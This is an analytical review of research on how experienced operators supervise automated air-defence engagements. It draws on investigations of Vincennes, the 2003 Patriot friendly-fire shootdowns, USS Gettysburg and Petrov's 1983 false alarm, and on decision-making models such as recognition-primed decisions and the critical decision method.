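# Modelling how experienced military operators respond to deviations and rare, high-consequence events in automated weapon engagements

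## Automated engagements and what is left to the operator

An air-defence system detects aircraft, missiles and other objects in the sky, identifies which ones threaten the ship, base or city it protects, and shoots those down. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that at least 89 armed forces operate such systems. Computers perform most of these tasks in modern systems, because a fast missile may leave only seconds to respond and a large raid can present more targets than people can handle. A crew of operators and their commander still supervises the system from consoles and has to catch exceptions, such as a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled as an incoming missile.

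Researchers have tried to describe, and where possible predict, how experienced operators respond to deviations and rare, high-consequence events in automated engagements. Their work comes from several fields rather than a single research programme: accident investigation, the psychology of expertise, signal detection theory (the mathematics of telling a faint signal from noise), computer simulation of human thinking, reliability analysis, and the legal and political debate about human control over weapons. Terminology differs between these fields, and sometimes between authors in the same field, so the basic terms need careful definition.

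### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to attacking it or deciding not to. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines the sequence as ending with an attack. The broader definition suits the study of operators better because holding fire is the right decision in many of the hardest cases. In an automated engagement, a machine carries out some or all of the steps while a person supervises.

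In a land-based battery with a radar, a command post and several launchers, for example, the radar sweeps its sector and registers an echo without the crew doing anything. The crew has already sited the radar, chosen the operating mode and loaded the routes that civil and friendly aircraft are due to fly.

The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a record of one object's positions over time, and calculates the object's speed, height and heading from it. The operator sees a symbol moving across a display and, in most cases, never sees anything else of the object.

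Identification means determining what the object is and whose it is. The machine compares the track with stored profiles, checks it against known flight routes, and triggers identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that queries an aircraft electronically and marks it as friendly if it answers correctly. A missing answer is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft may have broken equipment or the wrong code. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has followed the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system for more than 35 years, says the crew contributes outside information and context. For example, an operator may have heard on the radio that friendly jets are on their way home, or that a neighbouring battery has nothing on its screen at that spot.

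If several objects look threatening, the computer then ranks them by preset criteria and matches weapons to them. The crew applies the rules of engagement, which set out when and against what it may use force, and allows or prevents the attack. The machine largely handles the firing, launching and guiding the interceptor, though on Patriot the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The sensors then show whether the target is still flying, and the crew or the machine, depending on the mode, fires again or turns to the next track. A crew that has hit the wrong object may see much the same thing as after a correct shot, because the track stops in both cases.

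So the crew mostly uses its judgement to identify targets and decide whether to fire. These are also the dangerous steps. CNAS names target misidentification as the biggest cause of unintended engagements in combat.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only after a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. Patriot has a mode for each, called semi-automatic and automatic. The modes differ most clearly when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, because Patriot then launches the missile in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

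Definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" vary. Bode and Watts use a five-level scale based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and they class a machine that selects a target and waits for approval as "on the loop". They reserve "in the loop" for people who deliberate about targets themselves or choose from a list. The usual definition is easier to apply because it depends on a single fact about the system, but their objection to relying on it has some merit. They argue that at machine speed, approving the computer's choice and failing to veto it can become the same act. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that a Patriot operator has about 15 seconds to reject an automatic engagement, which they consider too short to sort out a false target or to establish by other means whose aircraft it is.

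The history of Patriot's automatic mode explains part of the difficulty. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a very high risk of error, given the threat. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where a track is far more likely to be ambiguous. The automatic mode also gave operators few ways to steer an engagement short of halting it. Hawley would keep the mode, since a salvo of ballistic missiles leaves no time to approve each shot, but he criticises the army for carrying it over into a different setting without thinking through what the crew would then have to do.

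### From doing the task to watching it

Engineers call the crew's role supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan arrived at the idea through space flight. Signals to a distant craft take minutes or hours, so people on the ground cannot steer it continuously, and he proposed dividing control between them and the computers on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies this idea to air defence. A traditional operator works the equipment directly and sees the result, whereas a supervisor works through a computer that also supplies nearly everything the supervisor knows about the equipment.

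Sheridan's scale of automation has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the operator. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto it. One step therefore separates "in the loop" from "on the loop", but the operator's job changes more than a single step suggests. Instead of having to approve each shot, an operator with a veto has to act only when something is wrong, and must notice the problem first.

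Sheridan leaves the supervisor five functions: planning, teaching the computer (for example, by changing its mode or settings), monitoring the automatic process, intervening when it strays, and learning from experience. An engagement that lasts seconds leaves time only for monitoring and intervening. Planning and teaching happen beforehand and learning afterwards, so a crew exerts much of its influence over a given shot hours or months before it.

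A second scheme, by Jens Rasmussen, helps explain which tasks remain with the operator. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control, as when a practised operator types a command. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule. In knowledge-based behaviour, people have no rule for the situation and must reason from their goals and their understanding of the system. Hawley and colleagues assign most of the skill-based work and much of the rule-based work to the machine, and reserve the knowledge-based work for the operator. The operator is therefore left with situations for which nobody has been able to write a rule, and these rarely arise. Major General Michael Vane, writing from the army's air-defence centre after the Patriot losses of 2003, described the working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

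Designers often divide the work this way by default, automating what they can at a reasonable cost and leaving the rest to people. Hawley and colleagues warn that the remaining tasks may not form a coherent job, and that operators without one have trouble building a mental model of how the machine turns inputs into actions. Without that model, operators have little basis for deciding how to respond when the machine behaves unexpectedly.

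### Four kinds of deviation

A deviation is any departure from what the operator, the plan or the machine's design leads one to expect. CNAS lists possible causes of an unintended engagement, including faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, bad intelligence, misidentification, malfunction and deception by an adversary. Investigators need such a list, but for modelling an operator it is more useful to sort deviations by the problem the operator faces. Four kinds cover most of them.

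One kind of deviation is a fault in the sensors or in identification. Cummings and colleagues describe "ghost" targets on Patriot screens, which are false tracks that appear when several batteries operate close together. Looking harder at the display may not help because the display itself is wrong, so the operator needs a second source of information.

Another case is an object that behaves unlike its label. Suppose the computer has marked a track as a ballistic missile, and the track levels off and begins a wide turn. Here the evidence is already on the screen, but the operator has to notice that the movement and the label disagree, and then doubt the label.

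A machine may also fail to work as designed, for instance by launching an interceptor after the operator has cancelled the shot. Operators at the console will find it hard to tell this from a machine working as designed in a way the crew has forgotten or never learned. One of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with this kind of confusion, when an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire.

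The remaining kind is a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the plan or the rules. For example, an airliner with an emergency on board might enter a zone that the planners had assumed would be empty of civil traffic. Radar, identification and launchers all work correctly, but the rules prescribe the wrong action or don't cover the case.

Real incidents can combine these. A friendly jet with failed IFF equipment may also be off its route for a reason no planner considered, and an operator who has explained away the missing reply may explain away the route as well.

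### Rare events and ordinary figures

Many deviations do no harm. A rare, high-consequence event is one that an operator may never face in a career and that kills people if the crew mishandles it. The standard example is a friendly aircraft that the system misidentifies as a missile or an enemy. Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American one in 2024.

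Ordinary performance figures provide little information about such events, partly because they measure something else. *Patriot Advanced Capability (PAC)-3*, an assessment by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), records a flight test in which Patriot intercepted two short-range ballistic missile targets. The test is evidence that the system can hit missiles, but not of how a crew would treat an aircraft that the system had mistaken for one.

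Average scores can also hide rare, serious errors. A crew that handles 10,000 tracks correctly except for one, an airliner full of passengers, scores 99.99 per cent, and without the airliner it would have scored 100. The choice of denominator matters just as much. The two friendly aircraft that Patriot crews engaged in 2003 are a tiny number compared with all the hours the crews spent on watch, but they make up nearly one in five of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts.

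Trainers cannot simply stage the missing cases because, as Hawley and colleagues point out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and even some foreseeable faults have effects on the system that remain unknown until they occur. Tests can still provoke some of the errors. Hawley reports that in trials of later Patriot software, crews kept making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the test plan and operators met situations outside their training. He says that specialists can currently predict the kinds of error well but their timing and number poorly. Anyone who offers a numerical forecast of such errors has to explain how it overcomes that limit.

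### What an operator model is for

An operator model is an explicit description, often a computer program, that predicts what an operator will notice, decide and do, and how fast. An experienced commander also has a sense of how the crew will react, but other people cannot apply that sense to new cases to find out where it fails.

Cummings and Guerlain (2004) simulated a future task in which one person supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness dropped significantly at 16 missiles, compared with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast tempos. A statistical model based on such results can estimate when a supervisor will be overloaded, but it does not predict what the same supervisor would do on seeing one missile behave strangely. That response is harder to model and matters more for friendly fire.

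Such models can predict how a human supervisor will respond, so that designers and commanders can find out before an accident whether the person has the time and information to intervene. They can also specify how a machine should respond when no human can, because the raid is too large, the data link has failed, or the decision window has closed. The decision window runs from the first usable sign of a problem to the last moment the operator can still change the outcome. The 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, as CNAS quotes it, contains a very simple specification of this kind. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement in the time its commander intended to break it off or seek further human input.

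A model that predicts operators' behaviour well can be a bad specification for an autonomous weapon, because a good predictive model matches what operators do, including their mistakes. According to Hawley, the Patriot crews of 2003 did what they had been trained to do, and their training favoured rote drills and trust in the system. A good predictive model of those crews would therefore predict that they fire on the friendly aircraft, and using it as the specification for an autonomous weapon would build in the same error.

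Long experience does not guarantee the right response, so what experts do and what they ought to do are separate questions. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and that human operators made most of the misidentifications. Combat there differed from air defence, but the finding is a reason not to treat the human response as correct by definition. A standard for the right response has to draw on the law of war, the rules of engagement and what the crew could have known at the time.

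Hawley observes that routine personnel practice moves Patriot operators out of hands-on roles before they become truly proficient. A model of expert operators may therefore overestimate the skill of the crew actually at the console.

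## What investigations show about crews facing deviations

Accident investigations are the main public evidence of how real crews, with whatever training and experience they had, handled an engagement that went wrong. The public record is detailed enough to reconstruct three cases: USS Vincennes in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024. The same questions apply to each: what the crew expected, what deviated, which cues could have corrected the mistake, how much time there was, and what the machine and the crew each did.

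### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerized combat system that tracks what the radar detects and helps the crew rank threats. Aegis recorded its data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could check the crew's recollections against those records.

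The crew of USS Vincennes expected an attack. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, and intelligence reports had placed Iranian F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas. They also knew that missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors aboard the frigate USS Stark the year before.

The deviation was a civil aircraft in the middle of that fight. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from an airfield used by both airliners and the air force, and its route led towards the ship. When an operator queried it by IFF, he noted a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty's team concluded that the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield while the airliner flew out of it. The crew also looked for the flight in a list of commercial departures and missed it.

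Several cues pointed to an airliner. According to the recorded data, the aircraft climbed steadily inside a civil air corridor and answered IFF queries with a civil code. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged it no threat. However, Aegis's large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive numbers to tell a climb from a descent.

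Fogarty estimated that about 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between when the captain first heard of a possible threat and when he decided to fire. He spent part of that time directing the fight with the gunboats. The machine tracked the aircraft correctly throughout and did not fire until a person approved the shot.

The crew sent repeated warnings by radio and got no answer. Operators then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it approached, the opposite of what the system had measured. Captain Will Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, then approved firing two missiles.

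Investigators attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to people unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. Later analysts suggested confusion over track numbers instead. Vincennes and Sides had each given the airliner a track number, and when the data network merged the two records, the number Vincennes had been using passed to another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. Both explanations may be partly right, but the first requires a model of how expectation changes what people read on a screen, and the second requires a model of how people remember and update labels.

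### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 Patriot engagements by American units during the invasion of Iraq. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) Nine of the engagements destroyed ballistic missiles. The other two, or 18 per cent, were friendly-fire incidents that destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three aircrew.

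Patriot crews were expecting Iraqi missiles when, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot computer classified a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew therefore believed that a missile was heading for them. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for this classification were very broad and that the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's IFF had probably failed, so it sent no reply that could have contradicted the classification.

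The best remaining cue was the flight path, which needed time to develop. British investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. They also found that the crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, believing that a missile was heading for its own radar. Part of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which made it harder to get a second opinion from headquarters.

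According to Hawley, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could not then engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a second look at each target.

The F/A-18 was lost under this arrangement on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The first available launcher fired without any further order. The director had wanted only to prepare for a shot, but he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot what a ready launcher would do in that mode.

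Hawley gives two slightly different accounts of the error behind that engagement. In his 2007 report, the computer misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his 2017 essay, the error began when interference created a false track, one with no real object behind it. An operator can spot a misclassified aircraft if it moves unlike a missile, but a false track may offer no such clue.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning of it.

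#### Hawley's diagnosis

Major General Vane asked Hawley's team to find out how the air-defence branch had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than write another step-by-step account of them. The team spent much of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, and watching crews train and operate. Hawley presents the findings as a chain of causes that began years before the war.

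The chain of events began when Patriot's designers left operators with whatever tasks remained after automation. Operational tests then showed that the system's engagement logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training and procedures never covered it. Users continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 reinforced that belief. The culture that followed emphasised, in Hawley's words, "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews who were good at the rote drills believed they were ready for combat, and the Army's evaluations reinforced this impression because they tested the same drills. Inexperienced people also held key positions in the battery and the battalion. Hawley concludes that these conditions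 made the crews prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

The diagnosis fits the Tornado case better than the F/A-18 case. The crew that fired on the Tornado accepted a label that turned out to be wrong. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case gave his order to keep the option of firing, not out of blind trust in the computer, and he lost track of the mode the batteries were in. The standby rule made this mistake possible. Commanders had introduced it to increase human control, but under it, an order to prepare became the last human step before a launch. Better judgement about targets would not have helped the director, because he didn't realise he was deciding to fire.

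Hawley's diagnosis must also be consistent with the nine correct engagements, in which crews from the same branch had the same culture and training. Crews who trust the computer act correctly whenever its label is right. Hawley's causes therefore explain why the crews had so little protection against a wrong label, but the wrong labels came from the software, the interference and the missing IFF reply.

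### USS Gettysburg

In December 2025 the US Navy released a redacted investigation into the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which ran air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet just after its crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

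The cruiser's crew expected missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that the carrier's aircraft had attacked hours earlier. A US official told the defence news site TWZ that the ships had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Observers on Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). If that had been true, anything still flying towards the ships would have been suspect.

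The deviation was that the cruiser's equipment did not mark several jets still in the air as friendly. Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, described stale displays and replies that did not match other sensor data. The watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts.

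This handover matters for modelling because an operator who knows that IFF is unreliable will give little weight to a missing reply, while one who believes it works will treat the missing reply as a sign that the aircraft may be hostile. The two can see the same screen, reason equally well and reach different conclusions, so a model needs to represent what the operator believes about the equipment as well as what the screen shows.

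Gettysburg had also lost Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities. According to Air Force Times, the link was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. In the investigation's timeline, the ship fired its missiles at around 11:25 p.m., so the outage had apparently ended about two hours earlier, but it may still have left the crew with an outdated picture of which aircraft were where. Investigators also list a continuing defect in the part of Link 16 that reports the precise positions of friendly participants, which is more directly relevant to the misidentification.

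Other sources of information were also weak. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew had to reduce radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the engagements, and that the radar plane overhead had problems with its radar. The Houthi response had led commanders to reassign some strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain enough that he raised it with his superiors.

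Some cues could still have corrected the mistake. Investigators quoted by the Washington Times cited "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. During the engagement, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on tracks that others had identified as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio told the cruiser to stop shooting. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

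The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, a finding quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Because this finding covers the whole strike group, it does not imply that any one person had all the information. Some people knew that IFF was faulty, others could see the friendly tracks, and the captain had to decide. A model of a single operator would leave out the failure to combine this information.

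The IFF problems had gone on for weeks, long enough to warn every watch, but only about a minute separated the two launches. Air Force Times quotes the finding that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An order that late could not have saved the second jet, although the investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at it.

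The system presented the jets as unknown, and the crew came to treat them as anti-ship cruise missiles. It remains unclear whether the software or a person supplied the missile label. The captain decided to engage, so nominally a human was exercising judgement over an automated picture, much as on Vincennes. Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s*.

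Much of the blame falls on how people worked together. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of integrated training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up firmly when they see a mistake) on the cruiser. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness", a poor grasp of what was happening around him, and that his team could not help him regain it. They concluded that his decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent.

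Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire on it. This may be the most informative part of the case for modelling operators, because the same crew with the same faulty equipment reached a different outcome within a short time. Public accounts do not explain why. Somebody may have recognised the aircraft, a call to cease fire may finally have got through, or the track may never have met the conditions for a shot. Each explanation would support a different model.

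### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

A more recent friendly-fire incident is included only for comparison. On 1 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command at first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a missile battery. Sources familiar with initial incident reports then told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026).

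Central Command declined to confirm that account while its investigation continued, and no findings appear to have become public by early October 2026. The most recent official record is a Congressional Research Service tally that lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). If the report about the pilot is right, the incident offers little evidence about how people supervise an automated battery. It does resemble the Gettysburg case in that the Kuwaiti forces were, according to a source, already on edge when the jets appeared on radar. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before.

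### Petrov's refusal

The best-known example of an operator who correctly rejected a machine's warning is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a Soviet nuclear early-warning command centre that monitored American missile fields by satellite. The system reported one launch from the United States and then four more.

Petrov doubted the warning partly because he expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He was also an engineer who knew the satellite system well, and he knew it was new and not fully reliable. Ground radars had not confirmed a launch, although missiles at that distance would not yet have been in their view. He had minutes to report, since his superiors would need most of a missile's flight time of roughly half an hour to decide on a response. He reported a false alarm. Soviet investigators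 later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov's case is only partly comparable with the others. His system only gave warnings, and no weapon would have fired if he had done nothing. He had to decide whether to pass on an alarm for others to assess, whereas Rogers had to decide whether to destroy an aircraft he believed was about to attack his ship. Petrov also had an unusually strong cue in the number of missiles. An air-defence crew facing a single aircraft or missile has no such cue, because attacks by one aircraft are common enough, as the Stark's crew had found.

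Most of what the public knows about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. A former commander confirmed the false alarm, but no public recording shows what Petrov noticed at the time or in what order. He told interviewers that he had been far from certain, and once put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. If that is accurate, his decision not to report an attack was a guess informed by his good knowledge of the system's weaknesses. Another officer with the same knowledge might have reported one.

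### What a modeller can learn from these cases

Investigations supply material that is hard to get from a laboratory. They list the available cues and, where the equipment recorded them, when each one appeared. They also reveal errors that few researchers would think to include in an experiment, such as a safeguard that changes the meaning of an order.

Cases in which two people judged the same object differently are especially useful for testing a model. A model that predicts a shot when given the information Rogers had should predict restraint when given the information Carlson had. If it predicts a shot in both cases, it represents the pressure of the situation but not how each person judged the object.

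A poor model can easily fit the record of Patriot engagements. The single rule "fire whenever the computer classifies a track as a missile" reproduces all 11 American engagements in 2003, because the computer classified all the targets, nine ballistic missiles and two aircraft, as missiles. But the rule cannot predict when a crew will doubt a label. To test that, a researcher would need cases in which the computer reported a missile and the crew declined to fire, which a count of launches leaves out.

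This is selection bias. Investigators begin with an accident and work backwards, so they learn how often a condition was present when things went wrong. A modeller needs the reverse, namely how often things go wrong when the condition is present. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(shootdown | fault) = P(fault | shootdown) × P(shootdown) / P(fault)

An investigation gives some information about the first term on the right, the chance that a fault was present given a shootdown. It does not show how often shootdowns or faults occur overall, because those frequencies also depend on all the watches when nothing happened.

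A Navy officer told TWZ that the software problem affecting IFF on Gettysburg was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board", and that more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in sustained combat operations. Many crews may therefore have worked with a similar fault, but the public record shows only Gettysburg shooting down a friendly jet. The fault probably made the mistake more likely, but by itself it rarely led to one. The Gettysburg report doesn't show what the other crews did differently, or whether they were just lucky.

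Hindsight affects which cues investigators collect as well as the blame they assign. Once they know that a track was a friendly jet, they look for evidence that it was friendly, and the resulting list of missed cues can make the answer seem obvious. But the crew saw those cues alongside others that pointed to a missile. A model that includes only the missed cues will make the operator look careless and the decision look easier than it was.

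The standard of judgement also differs between investigations. Fogarty assessed Rogers largely by what his crew had told him, and found his decision reasonable even though the information was false. The Gettysburg investigators assessed the captain's decision against all the information available to him, and found it wrong. That stricter standard might well have led to a harsher verdict on Vincennes, because the correct altitude was in the ship's computer all along. Labels such as "reasonable" and "error" in these reports therefore cannot be used directly as data on how well operators perform.

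Testimony needs similar care. Several people on Vincennes sincerely reported that the aircraft was descending, which the recordings rule out. Without the recordings, investigators might have concluded that it did dive at the ship. Petrov's account needs the same caution, because people who made the right choice can also reconstruct their reasons afterwards.

Secrecy removes further detail from the public record. The Army's board reports on the Patriot shootdowns are classified, and Hawley deliberately built his causal chain at a broad level instead of following the operators' actions one by one. Breaking Defense describes the Gettysburg report as the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together. The public record often explains why a crew was poorly prepared but not what each person saw and thought in the final minute, which an operator model has to predict.

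The largest gap in the record is crews that responded correctly. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but no shootdown followed, and he suggests that the Army took the war as a reason for confidence. Carlson's judgement is on record only because another ship fired. When a crew questions a false label and drops the track, there is usually no inquiry, although the console data from that watch could be as informative as data from an accident. Until armed forces collect those recordings, researchers have to ask good operators how they recognise a deviation.

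## How experts recognise a situation and how researchers draw out that knowledge

Experienced operators often sense that something is wrong with a track before they can explain why. Researchers study how such experts perceive and decide through cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods. They need a theory of expert decisions to guide their questions, and in air defence many have relied on the recognition-primed decision model.

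### The recognition-primed decision model

In older theories, a decision-maker lists the options, rates each one against weighted criteria and picks the one with the highest score. In *Decision Making in Action*, the psychologist Gary Klein (1993) proposed that experienced people under time pressure instead match the situation to a familiar pattern and check the first workable action, without comparing options. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), which applies Klein's model to naval air defence, cites his finding that experienced decision-makers consider no alternative in up to 90 per cent of their decisions.

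Suppose an officer at a coastal base sees a track approaching from the sea and recognises a patrol aircraft coming home from cues such as its speed, height and heading. Recognising a familiar situation brings to mind sensible goals, cues to monitor, expectations about what will happen next, and an action that worked in similar cases. Here the officer expects the aircraft to turn at a certain point and descend towards the runway, and the usual action is to leave it alone and keep watching.

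In a familiar case, the officer takes the most typical action. In a less familiar one, the officer first imagines how that action would play out, and might ask whether there would still be time to respond if the aircraft failed to turn. If the officer foresees a problem, they change the action, perhaps by calling the pilot first, or drop it and consider the next most typical one.

The model treats a deviation as a failed expectation. If the aircraft flies past the turning point, the officer has reason to doubt both the pattern and the action. The officer can then look for more information or consider another pattern, such as an aircraft with a navigation fault or an attacker imitating a returning patrol.

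The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), a chapter in a study of how to model behaviour for military simulations, describes a similar check in a form that programmers can use. The program assumes a situation S, works out the events E* that S should produce, and compares them with the observed events E. A close match supports S, and a poor match prompts a new hypothesis. Early programs reasoned only from events to situations, with rules such as "if E occurs, the situation is S", so they had no expected events against which to detect a deviation. They performed poorly, partly because they also ignored uncertainty and kept no memory of earlier events.

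To represent the comparison of E* with E, a modeller must decide how poor the match has to be before the operator abandons the pattern. An operator with a wide tolerance will miss real deviations, while one with a narrow tolerance will question every aircraft that strays slightly. The modeller must also establish when the expectation can fail. The officer at the coastal base learns nothing from the missing turn until the aircraft reaches the turning point, and by then much of the decision window may have passed.

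In an automated engagement, the computer often supplies the pattern as a label on the screen. The operator then contributes mainly by knowing how an object with that label should behave and noticing when it behaves differently.

### Building a story from conflicting cues

To explain decisions in situations that fit no familiar pattern, Hutchins and colleagues use a theory that Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed from research on jurors. Jurors arrange the evidence into a story that links events through causes and intentions, then choose the verdict that best matches the story. Their confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, whether a rival story is equally good, and how closely it fits one of the available verdicts. An air-defence crew with contradictory information can reason in a similar way, choosing between "engage", "monitor" and "do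 nothing" instead of verdicts.

A story can also explain away a true warning. For example, a crew might believe an approaching aircraft is friendly. The aircraft does not answer IFF, so the crew assumes the aircraft's equipment has failed. It is off its planned route, so they assume the pilot is avoiding bad weather. It does not answer the radio, so they assume the pilot has the wrong frequency. Each assumption is reasonable, and the story covers all the evidence.

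A simple calculation shows what the story costs. Suppose that each of these explanations applies to one friendly flight in ten, independently of the others. All three then apply to only one friendly flight in a thousand. Suppose also that one approaching aircraft in a hundred is hostile, and that a hostile aircraft would always show all three signs:

P(friendly and all three signs) = 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001

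P(hostile and all three signs) = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The aircraft is about ten times as likely to be hostile as friendly, although the crew's story sounds complete. This ratio depends heavily on the assumption that the cues are independent. If one electrical failure can knock out a jet's IFF, radio and navigation together, and one friendly flight in a hundred has such a failure, the two possibilities become about equally likely. An expert who knows which faults occur together therefore has information that a list of cues does not contain.

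The same process can keep a crew believing that an aircraft is hostile, as when they treat its climb as preparation for an attack. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* that experienced naval officers in simulator tests sometimes kept their first threat assessment for a whole scenario regardless of new information.

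### The critical decision method

When asked general questions about their work, experts tend to recite the official procedure. In the critical decision method, which Klein and two colleagues published in 1989, the interviewer instead asks about one real incident and usually goes through that incident several times, adding detail each time.

The interviewer first asks the expert to choose an incident in which their own judgement affected the outcome, then listens to the account without interrupting. A difficult case is more useful than a typical one because it forced the expert to do more than follow a drill. The interviewer then retells the incident and works with the expert to build a timeline, marking each point where the expert's understanding changed or they could have acted differently. Gaps and contradictions in the account often appear at this stage.

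At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they expected to happen next, and which other actions they considered. Finally, the interviewer changes details of the incident and asks what a novice would have missed. Experts often leave out cues that seem obvious to them, and a comparison with a novice can reveal them.

An invented example shows how an answer can become part of an operator model. During an exercise, a computer labels a track as a cruise missile, and the officer on duty holds fire. The timeline shows that she called a neighbouring unit 15 seconds after the label appeared, and that the unit identified a friendly jet 25 seconds later. Asked what prompted the call, she says the track was slowing down, and she expected a missile to hold its speed. She had considered waiting for the computer to correct the label, but did not know how long that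 would take. She says a novice would have accepted the label because the track's current speed was high enough for a missile, whereas she was watching how the speed changed.

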